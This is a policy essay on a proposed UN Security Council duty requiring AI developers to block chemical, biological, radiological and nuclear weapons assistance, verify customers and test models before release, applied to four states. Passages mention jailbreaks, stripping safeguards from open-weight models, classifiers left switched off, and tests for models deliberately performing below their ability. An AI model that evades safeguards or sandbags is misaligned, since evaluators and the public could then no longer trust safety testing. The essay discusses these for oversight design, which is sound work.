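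The 1540 Committee could collect the declarations but shouldn't run the reviews, because any of its members could obstruct them. In Resolution 1617 (2005), the Security Council strongly urged all states to follow FATF's standards on money laundering and left the evaluations to FATF. The Council could support an AI review body in the same way, and governments could set one up without waiting for a resolution.

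Statistics on objections to releases could mislead reviewers, because an authority that has never objected may be negligent or may have seen only safe models. Reviewers could learn more by giving the authority an invented test report with a serious fault, such as a trial too small to detect any uplift, and seeing whether its staff notice.

### What a state could show others

The reviewers would need evidence that a state could provide without giving away weapons knowledge or trade secrets. The easiest evidence to share is a summary of each test's method and result, without the questions and answers. However, other governments would have to take the summary on trust.

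An independent auditor can see what foreign officials can't and report only whether the developer met each requirement. That protects the developer's methods, but the government under review will usually license the auditor, and the developer will usually pay it. Reviewers should therefore be able to choose the auditor from a list approved by several states. They could also borrow a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment if it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

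Shared testing gives stronger evidence because each institute sees how the other reached its result. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model, covering biology and the strength of the model's safeguards. Close allies can do this, but American and Chinese officials seem very unlikely to test each other's unreleased models, and they probably shouldn't do so on nuclear questions.

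Rivals could still check each other's competence. The agency that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention sends samples only to laboratories that regularly pass tests on mixtures whose contents they don't know. An AI version of these tests could use a small model that its makers had trained to a certain level of ability in a harmless subject, such as an obscure branch of medicine. Every institute would get the same model and have to work out its level of ability and whether it was performing below that level when tested. An institute that got this wrong would be a poor judge of whether a model could help with a weapon.

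### Which verification methods suit safeguards

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with limits on training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that specialised chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, and an inspector checks whether the recorded training would have produced those snapshots. States would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from training a model on undeclared chips.

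Such methods can find only some of the developers that a government has failed to declare. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, about 3,200 of them would reach the duty's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. They would need around 5 megawatts of power, which is little for a data centre, so satellite images or electricity bills would be unlikely to reveal them.

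Once inspectors know who the developers are, checking that they have installed safeguards requires mostly different methods from checking that they obey limits on training. A misuse classifier uses so little computing power that nobody could tell from a data centre's chips or electricity use whether it was on.

| Method | Use for limits on training | Use for misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and data centres | Shows who could train a large model | Finds undeclared developers |
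| Chip snapshots and training records | Show how much computing a run used, and on what data | Could confirm that a developer filtered its data |
| Secure hardware that certifies which software ran | Could certify the training program | Could certify that the tested model and classifier were running together |
| Comparing a service's answers with those of the tested model | None | Shows whether customers get the model that passed |
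| Test requests and invented applications from abroad | None | Measure refusals and customer checks directly |
| Protected whistleblowers | Reveal hidden training | Reveal safeguards that someone has switched off |

Comparing answers already works for some models. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the versions Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different answers. Such a difference can have an innocent cause, such as compressing the model to save money, but a regulator would want to know about it. Secure hardware is less mature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues cautioned that some of the necessary technology had yet to be built or properly tested against attack.

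Checks from abroad make a safeguards duty easier to verify than most arms control. An inspector can't walk into a foreign missile factory unannounced, but an institute in Nairobi can open an account with an American chatbot and try to get past its safeguards. It can also download and test any open-weight model. If a developer had left its classifier off for a random 2% of conversations, 150 test conversations would have about a 95% chance of including at least one without it. The text should protect accredited institutes that run these tests, because a developer can't tell their requests from a real attacker's and may close the account or call the police.

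Outsiders could not have found the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers, because it affected only the company's contractors. They also can't check tests before release, models that a company uses only internally, or versions made for a government. For these, the reviewers would depend on audits and whistleblowers.

### When a government protects its developers or itself

A government under pressure may pass a law that satisfies the reviewers but do little to enforce it. FATF's experience suggests this will be common, since laws have improved much faster than results. Reviewers should therefore ask what the authority spends, how many of its staff can interpret a biology test, and how it responded to the last bad test result.

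A regulator may also have money and experts but be too close to a national champion. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and other countries largely accepted its approval. After a second crash in March 2019 brought the number of deaths to 346, China grounded the aircraft almost at once, and the United States was among the last to do so. European regulators then insisted on their own review before it could fly in Europe again. Countries that accept a foreign authority's AI tests should likewise keep the right to suspend that acceptance without waiting for the next review, and to do their own tests.

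The hardest case is a state that exempts its own agencies. Resolution 1540 is aimed at non-State actors, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments will insist on a similar exemption, and some have a legitimate need for one, because a laboratory that develops vaccines against biological attack may want a model that answers everything. But an exempt model is as dangerous as any other if someone steals it, and the thief could be an employee. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked in a laboratory of this kind.

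A state can also hide a weapons programme. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Safeguards against misuse by customers would not stop a state from doing this, and no government will let foreign testers examine its military models.

The exemption can at least be narrow. It should cover an agency's use of a model but not the developer's duty to test the model and protect it from theft. The exemption should end as soon as anyone outside the agency gets access. The state could declare how many exempt models it has without describing them. Other governments would have no reliable way to check the number, though an employee who knew it was false might tell them.

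## A draft duty applied to four states

The clauses on refusals, customers, testing, scope and review would fill a page or more, and every extra phrase is something a government can object to. Diplomats would probably want a single paragraph, with the details in the technical guidance. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 is a good pattern, because it opens with one order to all states and then lists what each must do. No government has proposed the text below, which only illustrates what an AI version might look like:

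> *Decides* that all States shall adopt and enforce effective laws requiring covered developers to:
>
> (a) prevent their models from giving unauthorised users meaningful assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
>
> (b) verify customers before giving them high-risk access; and
>
> (c) test each model for such assistance before release, and act on the result.

| Words | Why they are there |
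|---|---|
| "Decides", "shall" | They make the paragraph binding, unlike the "calls upon" that opens paragraph 8 of Resolution 1540. |
| "adopt and enforce" | A state that passed a law and then ignored it would be in breach. |
| "effective laws" | Paragraph 3 speaks of "measures", which could include a voluntary code. |
| "covered developers" | Experts can update the definition in the guidance as training methods change. |
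| "prevent" | It names the outcome, so it won't go out of date when safeguards change. |
| "unauthorised users" | Vetted biologists can keep their access. |
| "meaningful assistance" | A model may still repeat what is in a school textbook. |
| "verify" | The developer needs evidence, not just a name typed into a form. |
| "high-risk access" | Ordinary users don't have to show a passport. |
| "before release" | The developer learns of a danger while it can still keep the model back. |
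| "act on the result" | A developer can't find a danger, file the report and carry on. |

The draft also omits the word "appropriate", which the UN Security Council used seven times in paragraph 3 alone. That word lets each government judge its own efforts.

### How much EU and Californian law already covers

| Draft duty | EU law | SB 53, large developers | SB 53, other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
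| (a) Prevent weapons assistance | Required, as a duty to mitigate systemic risk: Article 55(1)(b) | Required only if the developer promised it: section 22757.12(a)(3) | Absent: section 22757.12(a) covers only large developers |
| (b) Verify customers | Encouraged: Code of Practice, Measure 5.1 | Required only if the developer promised it: section 22757.12(a)(3) | Absent: same provision |
| (c) Test before release | Required: Article 55(1)(a) | Required only if the developer promised it: section 22757.12(a)(2) | Absent: same provision |
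| (c) Act on the result | Required: Article 55(1)(b) | Required only if the developer promised it: section 22757.12(a)(4) | Absent: same provision |

Two entries are debatable. Article 55 doesn't expressly say that tests must come before release; that timing comes from the Code. Customer checks are not among the ten subjects in California's law, but a developer that listed them as one of its mitigations would have to carry them out. The text that AGORA reproduces uses "encourage" for actions such as disclosing more than the minimum and reporting incidents with weaker models, but not for safeguards.

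### An EU member state

France, the home of Mistral AI, already has most of what (a) and (c) require through EU law, but it could not enforce those rules itself. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the obligations on general-purpose models. The EU is not a member of the UN, so France would answer to the Security Council for the Commission's enforcement. EU members are used to this, since they carry out much of Resolution 1540's export control through a common EU regulation.

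The EU recently postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to WSGR Data Advisor, but did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. If it postponed those too, France would breach the international duty even if it had voted against the delay.

France would mainly need an EU amendment that makes customer checks compulsory. It would also need national rules for cases the AI Act does not cover, such as a model that a French company offers only outside the EU.

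European courts would look closely at how developers treat the people they deny access. In the 2008 *Kadi* case, an EU regulation had frozen a Saudi businessman's assets because he was on a Security Council sanctions list. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation because he had not had a proper chance to defend himself. The draft does not provide for reasons or an appeal, so a scientist who lost access to a model without either might make a similar argument.

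Developers' frameworks and model reports would be the easiest evidence of compliance to obtain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists CBRN among the systemic risks it addresses. But a framework shows only what a company promised. The AI Office's own evaluations would be stronger evidence. However, Article 78 requires the Office to protect trade secrets, so other governments might see only a summary.

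The word "prevent" is too demanding even for Europe. France would arguably be in breach each time a tester found a new jailbreak, even if the developer had met every EU requirement.

### The United States without a federal statute

The United States would need an act of Congress to impose this duty. American courts generally don't treat Security Council resolutions as law they can apply directly. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a federal appeals court held that private plaintiffs could not enforce a resolution on Namibia. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out some Council decisions without Congress, but it covers restrictions on economic relations and communications with foreign countries, such as trade embargoes. That makes it a poor basis for regulating how an American company tests a model it sells at home.

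The federal government might argue that SB 53 already satisfies the duty, since so many developers are in California. The draft doesn't clearly rule this out, because it doesn't explicitly require a state's laws to apply throughout its territory. The argument would still be weak, because California makes safeguards binding only on developers that promise them.

If Congress did act, the Commerce Department would be the most likely enforcer, as in the FRONTIER Act, and California's law could adapt fairly easily. A large developer's framework must already describe how it incorporates international standards, so companies would have to address technical guidance issued under the duty. Under AGORA's text of the law, the Office of Emergency Services can also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's own if it is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose the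 federal rule and then broke it would violate California law too. Congress could copy this method for testing and customer checks, which would give companies one set of rules and keep a second enforcer in case the first did nothing.

Until then, the evidence would mainly be published frameworks and transparency reports. These can show that a company tested a model, but not that the government would have stopped a bad release.

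The phrase "act on the result" is too vague for the United States, because a change to the terms of use might count as acting. The draft also allows too little time. A Chapter VII resolution binds at once, so the United States would be in breach until Congress passed a law. Developers might then challenge that law under the First Amendment by arguing that a duty to block answers restricts speech, and it is uncertain how the courts would rule.

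### China, where leading developers publish weights

China has written about this danger more explicitly than most governments, but its binding rules don't clearly deal with it. According to the law firm Linklaters, China has many AI rules, covering algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labelling, but no comprehensive AI law. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but it created no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

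China's clearest statement on weapons is in the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the framework warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, a concern close to that of Resolution 1540. China Daily quotes the framework as saying that extremists or terrorists could use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons. The framework attributes this risk both to what models learn in training and to systems that look up documents while answering.

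One of the framework's remedies is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. That suits a country whose developers publish weights, but it doesn't deal with the lookup systems. The framework also warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

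Since then, Chinese authorities have given the subject more attention. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a government white paper on arms control appears to be the first central government document to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals. The newsletter also reported that in September 2026 the CAC flagged risks from AI in biology.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed that month. It acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy afterwards. It also calls for research into agreed norms on catastrophic risks. This version isn't mandatory either, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

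China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern what chatbots say to the Chinese public. They forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, which could include instructions for a weapon. Chatbots that can influence public opinion need a security assessment. In 2024, the standards committee TC260 set a test for these services, under which a model had to refuse at least 95% of sample questions on forbidden subjects and no more than 5% of those on permitted subjects. The forbidden subjects were mainly political content and discrimination. A weapons duty could set the same two kinds of limit, but with a much higher required refusal rate for dangerous questions, since attackers can keep trying.

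A national standard has since replaced that document. CSET's translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* doubts that regulators can enforce the document's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete.

China already requires many online services to confirm users' real identities, often through a phone number. This requirement covers far more people than (b) would, but confirming a customer's identity doesn't show a developer whether that person has a good reason to study a dangerous virus. It also doesn't apply to people abroad who download the weights.

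Safety testing in China is developing quickly. A state-backed institution has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes another state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. But outside assessment remains optional. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission it.

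### Export control as a gate for weights

China's nearest equivalent to a check on publishing weights is a proposed export rule. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. According to Xinhua, the Commerce Ministry's spokesman said that some of them, such as AI for generating malicious code, could do harm if non-State actors obtained them. This is the same reasoning as in Resolution 1540, though his example concerns hacking rather than CBRN weapons.

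The proposal treats openness in almost the opposite way to a weapons duty. It would restrict the export of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), but a company that published such a model's weights would get an automatic licence. Models already published would be exempt. Access through an API, which lets the developer keep its safeguards in place, would also be exempt, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

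The automatic licence could still be useful because a company would have to apply before publishing, which would give the government a chance to ask for test results. China could meet much of the duty by granting the licence only if a tampered version of the model stayed below the limit for weapons help. China would also need a binding rule on safeguards for hosted models, which the CAC could issue and enforce, while the Commerce Ministry would handle the weights.

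Such a rule could come fairly soon. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States, and they note that TC260 began work on a formal standard for grading risks ten days after publishing Framework 2.0. Beijing is also preparing legislation and safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, though AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gives no timetable. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some analysts think policy on open weights may change soon.

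Foreign governments would have unusually good evidence of compliance for open models, because any institute could repeat the test on the published weights, though they couldn't confirm from the weights alone that a developer had filtered its training data. They would have much less evidence for hosted services.

The draft is both too vague and too demanding here. It doesn't say whether "release" means opening an API or publishing the weights. Z.ai opened the API for GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later, and it could claim that a single test in July covered both. But if "prevent" still applies after the weights are published, no developer could safely publish any capable model, and there would be no customers to verify under (b).

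*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers of openness, based on their demonstrated safety and the risks of their context, rather than treating openness as a goal in itself. A weapons duty needs only one boundary between tiers.

### A state that only hosts data centres

The draft would have almost no effect in Malaysia, where the imaginary Montreal company rents its servers. The Malaysian parliament could copy all three duties into law without binding anyone, because a company that rents out computers isn't a developer. A local business could download an unsafe open-weight model, run it in a Malaysian data centre and sell access to anyone. That business might not count as a developer either, because it didn't train the model.

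Malaysia would need a law that makes data centres identify large customers and stop running a model when the authorities order it. It could build on its existing export controls. The Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which helps to carry out Resolution 1540, covers sensitive goods and technology, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits to export advanced American AI chips. These controls apply when chips leave the country but do little about a foreigner who uses chips in Malaysia over the internet. The trade ministry could run the permits, but it would need help from the communications regulator or the police to act against a server at short notice.

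The developer's home state may know more about a model's deployment than the host state does. Xinhua explains that under China's proposal, a company that installed a restricted model on servers abroad would be exporting technology, with easier licensing if it used its own cloud. China would therefore have a record of the model's arrival in Malaysia that Malaysia itself might lack. Requiring the home state to notify the host would take very little effort.

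Paper records are weak evidence that a host state can act. Reviewers could instead run a drill in which another government asks Malaysia to stop a harmless test program on a named server and measures how long Malaysia takes. If it takes six weeks, the law isn't effective, even if it is well written.

The draft would be too demanding if a developer did move to Malaysia, because (c) doesn't say that another country's institute may run the tests.

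### The revised paragraph

Most of these problems have a short remedy, and together they produce a different text:

> *Decides* that all States shall, within two years, adopt and enforce effective laws throughout their territory, directly or through a regional organisation, that require:
>
> (a) developers of covered models, and companies that host those models for others, to maintain safeguards against the models giving unauthorised users meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to show through independent testing that the safeguards withstand the level of attack set out in the guidance;
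>
> (b) the same companies to verify customers before letting them fine-tune a covered model or use capabilities withheld from the public because they could help with such weapons, and to give refused customers reasons and an appeal;
>
> (c) developers to test each covered model before release, report the results to a national authority in time for it to object, and withhold any model to which it objects;
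>
> (d) developers to keep a model's parameters private unless tests, including attempts to remove its safeguards, show that its help with such weapons stays below the limit in the guidance; and
>
> (e) operators of large computing facilities to identify their customers, and to obey orders to stop running a model for which these duties have not been met.
>
> States may rely on each other's tests.

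The French case led to the wording on regional organisations, appeals and proof by testing. The American case led to the deadline, the reference to the whole territory and the authority's power to object. Point (d) addresses the Chinese case, and the duties on hosts and data centres address the Malaysian one. The guidance could excuse hosts from the safeguards in (a) for any model that has passed the test in (d).

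The biggest loss in the revision is the promise to prevent weapons assistance. If someone used an unforeseen jailbreak to get real help with a pathogen, the developer would be in breach under the first draft. Under the revision, the developer would have complied if it had passed its tests and kept its safeguards running, and the victims' government could complain only that the tests were too easy.

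The two-year deadline is also long enough that Anthropic, at its recent pace, would release several new models before any state had to act. But a shorter deadline would be unrealistic for many states. The EU took two years to get from the AI Act's entry into force to the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

The revision is about four times as long as the original, yet it leaves more to the guidance, including the level of attack and the limit on weapons help. Governments would be accepting figures they hadn't seen, which experts could later change. Some would refuse to vote for the text until the figures existed, and others would try to weaken them afterwards, when fewer people were watching.

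Point (d) would probably lose the most votes. A text without it would be easier for China to accept, but publishing a model would then become a way to avoid the other duties. If negotiators had to compromise, they could keep the principle in the resolution and raise the limit in the guidance, so that (d) applied at first only to models far more dangerous than a textbook.
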